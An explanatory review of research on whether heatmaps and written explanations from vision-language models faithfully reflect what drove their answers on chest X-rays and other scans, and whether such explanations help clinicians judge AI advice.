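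## Whether a heatmap shows what drove the answer

Swapping one X-ray for another shows whether anything in the image affected the answer. A heatmap is supposed to show which part did, but it can be wrong even when the model clearly uses the image.

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, warn that researchers often confuse an explanation's faithfulness (how accurately it reflects the way the model reached its answer) with its plausibility (how convincing it is to people). They give the example of a judge who receives a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's actual reasoning. They write that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case there. A radiologist shown a neat heatmap runs much the same risk of mistaking it for the model's reasoning.

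Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge whether an explanation is faithful by looking at it, because they would need to know how the model works, and anyone who knew that would not need the explanation. They also reject tests that compare explanations with human annotations. Annotations show what a model should have used, but a faithful explanation of a wrong answer may have to show that the model used something else. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) notes that researchers often measure plausibility by how closely a model's highlights resemble human ones. Overlap with a radiologist's outline also measures plausibility, so even a high score is weak evidence of faithfulness.

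An explanation that helps users make better decisions isn't necessarily faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would make better decisions with these highlights, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the model works.

### From a hot spot to a cause

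A person who trusts a heatmap usually reasons like this:

1. The question is whether the heart is enlarged, and the model answers "yes".
2. The heatmap is hottest over the heart.
3. Therefore the model based its answer on the heart.

The conclusion also depends on heat measuring how much a region affected the answer, and on the heat being elsewhere if the model had used something else. GLoRIA's maps give reason to doubt the second premise, because they hardly moved when McInerney and colleagues substituted a random sentence. Attention maps also give reason to doubt that heat measures a region's effect on the answer.

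In *See What You Are Told*, Kang, Kim and colleagues (2025) found that some patches of everyday photographs, mostly in the background, act as attention sinks in vision-language models. Performance hardly changed when they blocked attention to these patches, but it fell considerably when they blocked attention to the same number of randomly chosen patches.

A heatmap of attention weights can misrank patches because a patch's contribution depends on the size of its vector as well as on its attention weight. Suppose a background patch has a weight of 0.40 and a transformed vector of length 0.1, while a patch over the heart has a weight of 0.05 and a vector of length 2. The background patch contributes 0.04 and the heart patch 0.10. The background patch has eight times the intensity on the heatmap, although the heart patch contributes two and a half times as much.

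### Hiding the image one patch at a time

Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *Attention Without Grounding*, checked whether the hot areas of a heatmap are the ones that affect the answer. They divided each chest X-ray into a 16-by-16 grid and covered one of the 256 patches at a time with grey. For the patch in row $r$ and column $c$, they recorded

$$\delta_{r,c} = m_{\text{original}} - m_{\text{covered}}$$

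where $m$ is the margin by which the model favours its answer. A large positive $\delta$ means that covering the patch weakened the answer. Together, the 256 values form a causal map, which the researchers compared with the model's attention map. They used Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two maps rank the patches in the same order, 0 when the rankings are unrelated and −1 when one is the reverse of the other.

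The images came from PadChest, and 637 of the questions about them have a box drawn by a radiologist. The MedGemma rows in the table use 474 of those questions. The researchers had fine-tuned two of the MedGemma versions to answer more consistently when a question is reworded.

| Model | Correlation of attention with causal map | Attention inside the box | Causal effect inside the box |
|---|---|---|---|
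| MedGemma-4B | −0.098 | 8.7% | 14.8% |
| MedGemma-4B, five layers fine-tuned | −0.050 | 8.5% | 14.7% |
| MedGemma-4B, all layers fine-tuned | −0.168 | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B (8-by-8 grid) | −0.117 | 19.8% | 3.1% |
| LLaVA-RAD-7B | +0.137 | 6.6% | 0.5% |

Four of the five correlations are negative, with confidence intervals that exclude zero, but they are weak. Even at −0.168, one ranking accounts for less than 3% of the variation in the other. The maps therefore contain almost no information about which patches mattered, and the negative correlations don't justify treating the cold areas as the real evidence.

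Judging heatmaps by correlation alone would favor LLaVA-RAD, the model that uses the X-ray least. It has the only positive correlation, but its answers matched those it gave without any image 99.1% of the time. Covering a patch of the image can hardly change such answers, so the correlation compares attention with a ranking of tiny changes.

Qwen3-VL's maps could mislead a radiologist more easily. About a fifth of its attention fell inside the box, but only 3.1% of the causal effect did. The invented pneumothorax case had the same pattern: the heatmap highlighted the finding, but the cause of the answer was elsewhere. However, the grid was coarse, with cells about 5 centimetres wide on a typical chest X-ray.

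Other kinds of heatmap did no better. For this comparison, Sadanandan and Behzadan used only the size of each change, not its direction. Attention rollout, attention weighted by gradients, and integrated gradients had correlations between −0.18 and −0.28 for every MedGemma version. The correlation for Winsor-CAM, a relative of Grad-CAM, was close to zero, and RISE's was about 0.01.

The RISE result also raises a question about the causal map, because both methods hide parts of the image and observe the answer, so they should agree at least moderately. Sadanandan and Behzadan explain that the models barely respond to RISE's random masks, which leaves its maps almost uniform. If so, hiding parts of the image has little effect, and the ranking of the patches may depend on how the researchers hide them.

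On 300 questions from VinDr-CXR, the correlations for the three MedGemma versions were positive rather than negative, at +0.053 to +0.061. On both datasets, attention is almost no help in identifying which patches affected the answer.

A model can use the right region even if no heatmap reveals it. The researchers could not access the attention between text and image in CheXagent, a VLM specialised in chest X-rays, so they covered the radiologist's box and compared the effect with covering a random region of the same size. On VinDr-CXR, covering the box lowered the margin more than covering a random region did, by 0.568 with grey and 0.692 with blur. On PadChest the difference was 0.038, compatible with zero. Sadanandan and Behzadan suggest that CheXagent matches the annotation style of VinDr-CXR. A hospital could not assume that the result would hold for its own X-rays.

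### What the classifiers show about the test

The VLMs' attention maps also matched radiologists' markings poorly. On PadChest, the original MedGemma's attention had an overlap score of 0.037 with the true box. The overlap was higher with boxes that the researchers had shifted (0.042), resized at random (0.048) or placed far away (0.052).

On 643 samples from CheXlocalize, no VLM heatmap put more than 22% of its heat inside the radiologist's mask. Sadanandan and Behzadan checked that the test could detect a good heatmap by running Grad-CAM on two X-ray classifiers, DenseNet121 and ResNet50. Both classifiers' heatmaps matched the true masks significantly better than shuffled masks on every measure. The researchers therefore attribute the low overlap to the VLMs' heatmaps, not to the images or the scoring.

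The VLMs and the classifiers differ less than this suggests. One classifier put 20.9% of its heat inside the masks, slightly less than the best VLM result of 21.4%, so the 22% ceiling doesn't separate the two groups. That classifier's hottest point fell inside the mask 37.5% of the time, 12.5 percentage points more often than with shuffled masks. With gradient-weighted attention, the hottest point for one fine-tuned version of MedGemma fell inside the mask 39.7% of the time, 17.1 points more often than with shuffled masks.

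One test of the classifiers bears on faithfulness. Sadanandan and Behzadan revealed an X-ray to DenseNet121 bit by bit, starting with the hottest areas of the heatmap, and measured how quickly its score rose. The result was 0.690, compared with 0.666 for a random order, a significant but small difference. The main gap in the study is that they report no correlation between the classifiers' heatmaps and patch occlusion, so the correlation a good heatmap would reach is unknown.

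### Keeping only the cases where the marked region matters

A radiologist's box is a poor target for a faithful heatmap if the model never used that region. Xiong, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Visual Attribution for Chest X-ray Reasoning in Large Vision Language Models*, therefore built a test set, MedGround-Bench, from cases in which they had evidence that it did. They started with X-rays from ImaGenome (the Chest ImaGenome dataset behind GEMeX), VinDr-CXR and PadChest-GR, and asked "Is there evidence of [finding] in the image?" about findings with boxes. Each question then had to pass three steps, separately for each model:

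1. The model answers the original question correctly.
2. The team edits the finding out of the boxes, and the model changes its answer.
3. The team edits everything outside the boxes instead, in two versions, and the model keeps its answer both times.

They made the edits with RadEdit, a diffusion model that Pérez-García, Bond-Taylor and colleagues (2023) developed for testing X-ray models. A diffusion model creates an image by removing noise step by step. The user draws an edit mask, and the model follows an instruction such as "No pneumothorax" inside it. The user can also draw a keep mask, and the program restores the area inside it to the original at every step. Outside both masks, the model may make small changes so that the edit blends in.

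Few questions passed the filter, which removes answers that do not depend on the marked region. MedGemma-4B answered 57.9% of the ImaGenome questions correctly, and 19.9% passed all three steps. Gemma3-4B answered 84.7% correctly, but only 3.0% passed. The correct answer to these questions is always "yes", as with the MS-CXR questions, so a model that tends to answer "yes" scores higher. Across six open-weight models, 1,880 questions remained when the models answered directly, and 2,060 when they reasoned step by step first.

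Xiong and colleagues then tested 11 existing methods. For direct answers, the table shows the average IoU with the boxes for several of these methods and for the team's own method, MedFocus.

| Method | ImaGenome | PadChest-GR | VinDr-CXR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention rollout | 2.7% | 2.8% | 0.7% |
| Best single attention head | 15.9% | 14.3% | 6.9% |
| Integrated gradients | 11.7% | 13.1% | 9.4% |
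| Grad-CAM | 34.5% | 20.3% | 8.5% |
| Gradient-weighted attention | 39.2% | 22.7% | 7.7% |
| RISE | 19.2% | 16.8% | 10.1% |
| Occlusion | 22.2% | 20.6% | 13.6% |
| MedFocus | 54.3% | 33.0% | 14.9% |

Gradient-weighted attention has the highest IoU of the eleven existing methods on ImaGenome and PadChest-GR, but its boxes must have enclosed practically the whole image. They covered at least 99.9% of the marked area on every dataset, with a precision no higher than their IoU. A user would get roughly the same scores by drawing a box around each entire X-ray, and the other ten methods scored lower than that on ImaGenome and PadChest-GR.

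The low scores come partly from how the team turned heatmaps into boxes. They kept only the hottest tenth of each map, while the ImaGenome boxes cover about 39% of the image on average. Occlusion had a precision of 60.3% on ImaGenome, so most of the area it marked was inside the boxes, though it missed much of the boxed area. When the team chose the best threshold for each model, the average IoU over the three datasets rose from 20.4% to 25.8% for occlusion and from 13.2% to 26.4% for integrated gradients. A box around the whole image would score about 26%, so even with better thresholds these methods only do about as well as that. Still, occlusion's precision suggests that it finds some of the evidence and misses the rest.

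### How MedFocus works

MedFocus works in four steps and covers whole anatomical regions instead of small patches. Its 11 regions include each lung, the heart's outline, the collarbones and the lower corners of the lungs.

**Find the regions.** MedFocus starts from a normal X-ray on which the regions are already marked and maps it onto the new one by optimal transport. One can picture the brightness of each image as sand. The method looks for the cheapest way to move the sand of the normal X-ray into the shape of the new one:

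$$\min_{T \ge 0} \sum_{i,j} C_{ij} T_{ij} + \lambda_1 D(T\mathbf{1} \,\|\, \mu_{\text{ref}}) + \lambda_2 D(T^{\top}\mathbf{1} \,\|\, \mu_{\text{new}})$$

Here $T_{ij}$ is the amount of brightness moved from pixel $i$ of the normal image to pixel $j$ of the new one, and $C_{ij}$ is the squared distance between them. The terms with $D$ penalise a plan whose totals differ from the actual brightness of the two images, $\mu_{\text{ref}}$ and $\mu_{\text{new}}$. They allow some mismatch because disease changes the amount of bright tissue, as when fluid fills part of a lung. The pixels that receive most of the brightness from the normal heart become the heart region in the new image. MedSAM, a program for outlining structures in medical images, then cleans up the region's edges.

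MedFocus blacks out the bounding box of one region at a time. It also blacks out four natural pairs of regions together, such as both lungs.

**Measure the fall in probability.** For each covered region $c$, the model calculates how probable its original answer $y_1, \dots, y_T$ would now be:

$$\Delta_c = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \max\big(0,\ \log p(y_t \mid \text{original image}) - \log p(y_t \mid \text{region } c \text{ covered})\big)$$

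Each probability also depends on the question and the earlier tokens of the answer. The maximum with zero means that a region doesn't count if covering it makes the answer more likely.

MedFocus chooses the region that reduces the probability the most. If no region reduces it by more than a quarter, MedFocus marks the whole image, meaning that no single region explains the answer.

Suppose a doctor asks whether the heart is enlarged, and the model answers with the single token "yes" at a probability of 0.90.

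| Covered region | Probability of "yes" | Share of the original | $\Delta_c$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart | 0.18 | 20% | 1.61 |
| Left lung | 0.60 | 67% | 0.41 |
| Right lung | 0.81 | 90% | 0.11 |
| Both lungs | 0.54 | 60% | 0.51 |
| Right collarbone | 0.93 | 103% | 0 |

MedFocus marks the heart. If covering the heart had left the probability at 0.72, and covering any other region had left it higher, the smallest remaining share would have been 80%, and the method would have marked the whole image.

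The result is easy to interpret because it measures how much less likely the model's answer became when the region was covered. But it is also coarse. On ImaGenome, the selected area included the left lung in 75% of cases and the right lung in 74%. MedFocus cannot mark anything smaller than a region on its list, so for a nodule it marks a whole lung at best. This helps explain the low IoU of 14.9% on VinDr-CXR, where boxes enclose individual findings.

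### Do covered patches make the images too strange?

The main objection to occlusion is that the answer may change because the image looks strange, not because of what the rectangle hides. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (Jain, Salman and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from everyday photographs. When parts of a picture of a flatworm were blacked out, a convolutional network classified it as a crossword or jigsaw puzzle, no matter which parts were missing. Explanations from LIME, which hides regions much as RISE does, became indistinguishable from random ones.

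Covering parts of a medical image can bias a model towards a healthy diagnosis. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, show a brain scan that a classifier correctly labels "tumor". When they covered irrelevant areas, the classifier switched to "healthy" even though the tumour was still visible. A VLM with the same bias would become less sure of a pleural effusion whatever part of the X-ray the researchers covered, so irrelevant regions would look important.

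Two methods can reduce the problem. Jain and colleagues found that a vision transformer mostly kept its predictions when they removed the tokens of the hidden patches instead of painting the patches black. Most current VLMs use a vision transformer as their image encoder, but removing tokens requires access to it. Sridhar and colleagues trained a simple linear correction on a model's outputs so that its predictions on covered images matched those on complete ones. The correction needs only the output scores, and it reduced the bias in several kinds of medical data.

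Sadanandan and Behzadan used grey squares but also tried other fills, none of which produced a positive correlation for the main result. CheXagent responded more strongly when the box was covered with blur than with grey, the opposite of what one would expect if the grey itself were responsible.

Xiong and colleagues compared the effect of covering the region that MedFocus selected with that of covering a box of the same size elsewhere. The original answer's average probability was 0.22 with the selected region covered and 0.57 with the other box covered. This is weaker support than it appears, because MedFocus selects the region that lowers the probability most when covered, so covering almost any other box would lower it less.

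Small patches can also understate the importance of large findings. On a typical chest X-ray, one square of Sadanandan and Behzadan's grid is about 2.5 centimetres wide. If the model relies on a whole enlarged heart, covering one square leaves most of it visible and may barely change the margin. Jacovi and Goldberg note that heatmaps and erasure tests assume that each part of the input contributes independently, which is not true in this case. Correlations could therefore be low even for a faithful map. This cannot fully explain the low correlations, because the MedGemma versions' causal maps still placed more of their weight inside the radiologists' boxes than their attention did.

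### Can researchers trust edited images?

Realistic edits avoid leaving a black rectangle in the image, but they may remove too little. Gurram and colleagues had specialists read 36 images that a program had edited to remove the lesion, and the specialists still reported the finding in 16. If a model gives the same answer after such an edit, the answer may still be correct.

An edit can also leave traces. Gurram and colleagues trained a classifier to detect edits, and it distinguished edited images from originals with an AUROC of 0.826, even when the edit was nowhere near the lesion. To separate the effect of editing from that of removing the lesion, they made edits of the same shape elsewhere in each image, and they also varied what they changed at the lesion. They tested an early version of MedScope-4B, a small model they had trained on edited images. The table shows how often it no longer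 reported a lesion it had found in the original.

| Edit | Lesion no longer reported |
|---|---|
| Same shape, elsewhere in the image | 4.2% |
| Lesion erased, then its original pixels pasted back | 7.0% |
| Ring around the intact lesion | 7.7% |
| Half of the lesion erased | 19.6% |
| Whole lesion erased | 86.7% |

The answers vary far more with how much of the lesion was removed than with whether the image was edited. Researchers who test heatmaps by editing images could use the same checks.

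They would still need unedited images. The finished MedScope-4B did far better than the leading commercial models on edited images, but it did no better than the model it was built from on 103 pairs of unedited colonoscopy frames, where each pair had one frame with a polyp and one without. These are not radiology images, but the result shows that how a model responds when a finding is edited out may not predict how it responds when the finding is really absent.

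An edit may also remove too much. Pneumothorax and chest drains usually appear together in an image editor's training data, so an instruction to remove one can also remove the other. Pérez-García and colleagues added the keep mask to RadEdit to prevent this. When they removed a pneumothorax but kept the drain, a classifier still predicted pneumothorax because it had been detecting the drain.

Xiong and colleagues describe using edit masks but no keep masks. If a drain runs through the box, RadEdit could erase both the drain and the pneumothorax. A model that relied on the drain would change its answer, and MedGround-Bench would include the question as a case where the model used the pneumothorax.

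### Does MedGround-Bench favour MedFocus?

MedGround-Bench covers only a small part of what models do, because only 1.4% to 20.3% of the questions passed the filter, depending on the model and dataset. The excluded cases include wrong answers, correct answers based on something outside the box, and probably many answers that depend on the overall shape of the chest, such as the width of the heart relative to the ribs.

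Xiong and colleagues reply that a test needs cases with a known target, and that wrong answers have none. This is reasonable for comparing methods, and the existing methods did poorly even on these comparatively clear cases. But MedFocus's 54.3% doesn't measure how well it would expose a model that uses the wrong evidence, which is the main reason to want a faithful heatmap. The filter also shows only that the marked region was necessary, so other areas that a map highlights may also contain evidence the model used.

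MedFocus might also have an advantage because both it and the filter define a region's importance by what happens when the region is removed. However, plain occlusion and RISE do the same, and both had a lower IoU on all three datasets. Xiong and colleagues also tried MedFocus with RadEdit in place of black boxes. The average IoU fell from 37.9% to 32.3%, whereas it should have risen if similarity to the filter explained MedFocus's success.

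The comparison with occlusion and RISE is not entirely fair, though. Both covered squares of 8 by 8 pixels, about 1.4 centimetres on a typical chest X-ray, while MedFocus could cover a whole lung. RISE also used 64 random masks per image, although it normally needs thousands. Much of MedFocus's lead may therefore come from covering larger areas, and less from locating the anatomical regions. Occlusion with lung-sized windows at regular positions would settle this.

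The list of regions is a more serious problem because MedFocus takes its 11 regions and its normal X-rays from ImaGenome, which is also one of the test datasets. ImaGenome's reference boxes mark the same kind of anatomical regions, so when the reference box is around the left lung and MedFocus selects the left lung, a high IoU is almost guaranteed. Consistent with this, MedFocus's lead over a box around the whole image is largest on ImaGenome, at about 15 points, compared with about 10 on PadChest-GR and 7 on VinDr-CXR.

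The two other datasets do not share this connection, so the PadChest-GR score of 33.0% is a better estimate than 54.3% of how MedFocus would do on new X-rays with large boxes. For small findings, 14.9% is more realistic. MedFocus has the highest IoU on both datasets, but its lead over occlusion on VinDr-CXR is only 1.2 points, and occlusion has higher precision on VinDr-CXR and PadChest-GR.

### What a heatmap should pass

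Jacovi and Goldberg expect that no explanation of a complex model will ever be perfectly faithful. They propose asking whether an explanation is faithful enough for a particular model, task and kind of input. For heatmaps in radiology question answering, the following tests would be a sensible minimum:

- **The answer depends on the image.** If it does not, as with LLaVA-RAD, no region can explain it.
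- **Hiding the hottest area changes the answer much more than hiding equal areas elsewhere.** The result should hold for several kinds of hiding, such as grey, blur and a realistic edit that a radiologist has checked.
- **The hot area is enough to support the answer.** With the rest of the image hidden, the answer should mostly stay the same. This test creates the strangest images, so it needs a correction for them.
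- **The map finds a cause that the researchers planted.** They could train a model on X-rays in which every pneumothorax comes with a drain, confirm that the model relies on the drain, and check that the heatmap marks it.
- **The map also passes on wrong answers and on X-rays from another hospital.**

Overlap with a radiologist's box does not test whether a heatmap shows what drove the answer. If a model relied on a drain outside the box, an accurate heatmap should highlight the drain and therefore fail to match the box.

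No heatmap in the two studies has passed all of these tests. The attention and gradient maps of MedGemma and Qwen3-VL already have trouble with the hiding test. MedFocus does better on it by design, because it marks the region that had the largest effect on the answer. However, it can only mark regions on its list, and its published scores cover only correct "yes" answers.

If Grad-CAM on the two classifiers also had almost no correlation with patch occlusion, the causal maps would be as suspect as the VLMs' heatmaps. If removing tokens instead of painting patches grey produced clearly positive correlations on several datasets, attention maps would be more credible than this section suggests.

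Larger models might also behave differently. The VLMs in both studies have 3 to 12 billion parameters, and Xiong and colleagues found that larger models and medically trained ones tended to rely more on the marked regions. Outsiders can test the leading closed models only by covering parts of an image and asking again, and if the provider returns no probabilities, they can see only whether the answer changes.

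## Whether radiologists can use the explanations

A heatmap could show exactly what drove an answer and still not help the radiologist reading the scan. Developers often call their explanations "clinically meaningful", but they mean different things by it. *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images* (Nady, Salem and colleagues, 2026) calls the regions its heatmaps highlighted clinically meaningful because they overlapped well with the tumours that radiologists had outlined. *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT* (Baskerville, Willaime and colleagues, 2026) uses the phrase for information that radiologists rated as useful for accepting or rejecting the AI's advice.

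The phrase can stand for at least four claims:

- The explanation marks the right place.
- It says what is abnormal there.
- It reveals when the answer is wrong.
- It leads to better decisions.

A heatmap can mark a relevant part of an image without helping a radiologist judge the model's answer. Suppose a model answers "pneumonia" and its heatmap marks the base of the left lung. Pneumonia, collapsed lung tissue and fluid can all whiten that area on an X-ray, so the same heatmap would fit any of the three answers. A radiologist who has already noticed the white area learns nothing from the heatmap.

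Measuring how well a highlighted region overlaps with a radiologist's outline tests only whether the explanation points to the right place. To test whether explanations help radiologists notice errors, researchers have to include cases the model answers incorrectly. Testing whether explanations improve decisions also requires a comparison group that sees the model's answer without an explanation, since a good answer can help on its own.

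### How radiologists explain an X-ray to each other

In *Explainable AI And Visual Reasoning*, Kaufman and Kirsh (2023) observed seven radiologists and six residents (doctors in specialist training) interpreting 12 chest X-rays and explaining them to colleagues. The paper divides the explanations into seven kinds of information. The table applies these seven kinds to the paper's simplified example, a hazy patch that might be COVID, and compares them with a typical heatmap, which comes with a diagnosis and a probability.

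| Part of the explanation | In the example | In a typical heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Region | A "blob" on the X-ray | Yes |
| Finding | A ground-glass opacity, recognisable by its hazy shape | No |
| Impression | An infection such as COVID, given the pandemic | Only the diagnosis |
| Next step | A follow-up CT | No |
| Uncertainty | "Might be" | One probability for the diagnosis |
| Alternative | The patch could be an artifact | No |
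| How to read the image | What to check next | No |

The radiologists usually moved from the region to the finding and from the finding to the impression. A colleague can therefore agree that the patch is hazy but dispute that it is an infection. A heatmap leaves out the finding. Kaufman and Kirsh show one labeled "pulmonary edema" with a probability of 0.824, and a reader who doubts the label cannot tell where the model went wrong.

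Kaufman and Kirsh suggest that AI explanations should follow the same steps as human ones. This would make a written reason easier to check, but it would not make it faithful. They point out that a model may use statistical patterns that radiologists have no words for. They did not test whether such explanations improve decisions.

### Four questions that a picture struggles to explain

When the answer to "Is there a pneumothorax?" is "no", a heatmap has no single spot to mark. A radiologist would follow the edge of each lung and check that the lung's markings reach the chest wall. A picture could outline those edges, but it would not show that the model had checked them.

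Saporta and colleagues suggest showing what would change the answer. The developer could do this by editing a pneumothorax into this patient's X-ray and gradually shrinking it. If the model switched to "yes" for a 2-centimetre rim of air but not for a 5-millimetre one, the doctor would know that its "no" rules out only the larger pneumothorax. The edits would need the same checks as heatmaps.

A radiologist can tell an X-ray from a CT at a glance by looking at the whole image, so an explanation could not improve the decision. Some other questions about scan type can be answered from a particular region. For example, the fluid in the brain's ventricles is bright on a T2 MRI and dark on a FLAIR MRI, so a heatmap over the ventricles would mark the right place. But the heatmap would look the same for either answer, so the explanation would also need to include whether the fluid was bright or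 dark.

Fluid in the lung tissue can affect most of both lungs, and a heatmap covering that much area gives the reader little to inspect. *XBench* (2025), a comparison of seven image-text models, found that when the disease was diffuse, the models' heatmaps were much worse at matching the regions radiologists marked. Even a perfect outline could not distinguish fluid from a widespread infection. Labeling separate signs, such as swollen vessels and an enlarged heart, would be more useful because the reader could check each one.

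Breast imaging has a similar problem. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Mammography* (Pesapane, Rotili and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of architectural distortion, in which the normal pattern of breast tissue is disturbed but there may be no distinct object to mark.

If a radiologist asks whether an effusion has grown since last week, a heatmap on today's X-ray can't show the change, because it would mark the effusion whether it had grown or shrunk. A useful picture would show both X-rays with the upper edge of the fluid traced on each. It would also label each X-ray with the patient's position, sitting up or lying down, because the fluid spreads out behind the lung when the patient lies down.

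Pesapane and colleagues describe a study of a model that estimates breast cancer risk. The model relied on features that resembled a lesion when the cancer appeared within about a year, and on general characteristics of the breast when it was more than three years away. A map with no clear focus may therefore be a good explanation of a long-term prediction but a poor one of a short-term prediction.

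### Written reasons and heatmaps in a test with 85 clinicians

Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024), in *Fool Me Once?*, tested whether explanations help clinicians tell correct AI advice from incorrect advice. Their 85 participants were doctors and medical students who had trained in reading chest X-rays but were not specialist radiologists. Each participant judged 80 X-rays. For each X-ray, an AI system suggested one finding, such as pneumonia, and the participant chose "not present", "maybe present" or "definitely present".

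Each participant worked through 20 cases in each of four conditions: the AI's suggestion alone, with a Grad-CAM heatmap, with a written reason, and with both. The researchers told participants that each condition used a different AI model, although the same classifier made all the suggestions. The researchers selected cases so that 70% of the suggestions were correct. The program that wrote the reasons received the suggested finding first, so the reasons could not have influenced the finding.

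Three radiologists rated each explanation from 1 to 7 for how much of it was factually correct. The ratings do not measure faithfulness, meaning whether the explanation reflects how the AI reached its suggestion. An explanation can score well even if the AI's suggestion is wrong. For example, if the AI mistakes collapsed lung tissue for pneumonia, the reason "there is an opacity at the left base" is still true.

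Across all cases, accuracy did not differ significantly between the four conditions. But when the suggestion was wrong, participants who had only the written reason were 7.3 percentage points less accurate than those who also had a heatmap, and 6.2 points less accurate than those who had only a heatmap. When a wrong suggestion came with a comparatively correct written reason, participants were 10.1 points more likely to agree with it than when they had no explanation.

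Participants over-relied on the AI when it gave a written reason, meaning they followed its advice more than it deserved. They agreed with it 67.3% of the time, compared with an average of 63.8% with the other types. The extra agreement helped when the suggestion was right but the explanation was poor. In those cases, accuracy with written reasons was 6.6 percentage points higher than with heatmaps and 5.7 points higher than with both together.

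Kayser and colleagues sort the cases into four groups:

| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| More correct explanation | Convincing: the user rightly agrees | Misleading: the user is more likely to accept the error |
| Less correct explanation | Confusing: the user may reject good advice | Revealing: the user may notice the error |

In the "convincing" and "revealing" groups, the quality of the explanation matches the correctness of the advice. In these groups, heatmaps and written reasons worked best together, with accuracy 6.3 points higher than with no explanation, 7.1 points higher than with written reasons alone and 4.5 points higher than with heatmaps alone. In the other two groups, accuracy with heatmaps fell by 4.9 points.

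Nobody knows at the time whether the advice is right, so a hospital cannot limit explanations to the cases where they help. For a hospital that wants to add explanations to every answer, the lack of an overall difference is therefore the more relevant result. That result depends on an artificial mix of cases, which the team chose to cover good and bad explanations about equally. Explanations would help more if they were usually poor when the answer was wrong, because a poor explanation would then warn the radiologist. Training a model to write fluent, plausible reasons for every answer could remove this warning.

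Participants' preferences poorly predicted what helped them. They ranked written reasons first, with an average rank of 1.85 out of 4, followed by written reasons combined with heatmaps (2.05), no explanation (2.98) and heatmaps alone (3.11). They also judged the heatmap model 17% less accurate than the one with written reasons, although the two were equally accurate. Explanations increased the average time per case from 36.0 seconds to 39.6 with a heatmap, 42.8 with a written reason and 43.1 with both.

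Specialist radiologists might find false statements in a written reason more easily than these participants did. The task was also narrower than VQA. The AI always suggested that a finding was present, so participants never had to judge a "no" answer, and they never asked their own questions.

### Boxes, example images and wrong advice

Specialists can follow wrong advice too. In *Care to Explain?*, a 2024 study in *Radiology*, Prinster, Mahmood and colleagues tested 220 physicians, 132 of them radiologists. Each diagnosed eight chest X-rays with advice from a simulated AI tool, which was wrong on two. Some were shown a box around the important area, and others a typical example of the suggested diagnosis to compare with the patient's X-ray. Radiologists had drawn the boxes and picked the examples.

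| | Box | Example image |
|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnoses when the advice was right | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| Correct diagnoses when the advice was wrong | 23.6% | 26.1% |
| Time spent on right advice | 19.0 seconds | 22.7 seconds |

Boxes led to significantly more correct diagnoses when the advice was right. When it was wrong, the difference was small and could be due to chance, and the study had few such cases. The team also measured "simple trust", or how quickly physicians came to agree with the advice. Boxes increased simple trust whether the advice was right or wrong. Yet physicians did not rate advice with boxes as significantly more useful, so they may not have noticed how the boxes affected their decisions.

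The effect of boxes also depended on the confidence that the tool displayed. When the advice was right, radiologists did better with boxes than with example images only if the displayed confidence was low, while the other physicians did better with boxes only if it was high.

Every X-ray appeared with right advice for some physicians and wrong advice for others, so harder cases cannot explain the drop in accuracy. One patient had a hiatus hernia, in which part of the stomach pushes up into the chest. When the tool's advice included the hernia, 149 of 170 physicians diagnosed it correctly, compared with 10 of 48 when the advice was that the X-ray was normal.

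Every physician in the study received advice with an explanation, so the study cannot show how many would have found the hernia on their own, or whether a box is better than an answer alone. In the RSNA press release, the radiologist Paul Yi, a senior member of the team, warned colleagues against relying too much on the computer and urged them to "stay mindful of our diagnostic patterns and training".

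In *2-Factor Retrieval for Improved Human-AI Decision Making in Radiology*, Solomon, Jalilian and colleagues (2024) asked 69 physicians, 25 of them radiologists, to diagnose 12 chest X-rays each. Physicians received no advice, the AI's diagnosis alone, the diagnosis with an optional heatmap, or the diagnosis with four X-rays of other patients with the same condition. The AI was right in two thirds of the cases.

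| Help given | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 24% |
| Diagnosis alone | 64% | 27% |
| Diagnosis and heatmap | 65% | 25% |
| Diagnosis and four example X-rays | 69% | 27% |

The diagnosis itself brought nearly all the benefit, and the heatmap added about one percentage point. Solomon and colleagues favour the example X-rays, but each of these percentages has a margin of error of 12 points or more. When the AI's advice was wrong, physicians were 25% accurate, but they did no better on the same cases without advice, so the AI had failed on X-rays that people also found hard. Without a group that worked without AI, the 25% would look like severe over-reliance.

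The heatmaps in this study came from an older neural network, while radiologists drew the boxes in *Care to Explain?*. Physicians might benefit from accurate boxes but get little from the heatmaps that models produce. Neither study compared the two directly.

### Step-by-step reasons from a language model

Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) ran the experiment closest to open-ended VQA, reported in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy in radiology*. They gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases, each with a short description of the patient and at least one CT or MRI image, and asked them to write down the diagnosis. Three groups also saw advice from GPT-4, which had received the same images and descriptions. One group saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation, another saw a list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, and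 the third saw a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. A fourth group had no AI.

The radiologists who received step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI, 7.2 points more accurate than those who received only a diagnosis, and 9.7 points more accurate than those who received the list.

Part of this advantage may come from better advice, since GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step and in 75% when it gave only a diagnosis. Spitzer and colleagues tried to separate the effect of the reasoning from the effect of more accurate advice. Step-by-step reasoning still had an advantage in a statistical model that accounted for whether the advice was correct. But it had no significant effect when they included only the cases in which GPT-4 was equally right or wrong in all three forms. This smaller set left out many of the cases in which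 the advice made a difference, so the question remains open.

Only one of the two comparisons supports the suggestion that step-by-step reasoning helps radiologists detect errors. Radiologists followed a wrong diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning only 30.4% of the time, compared with 63% to 80% for a wrong first suggestion from the list. But radiologists given a plain diagnosis with a brief explanation followed the advice at almost the same rate, 30.6%, when both the diagnosis and the explanation were wrong. The step-by-step reasoning may have done no harm here, but there is little sign that it helped radiologists detect more errors than the plain diagnosis did.

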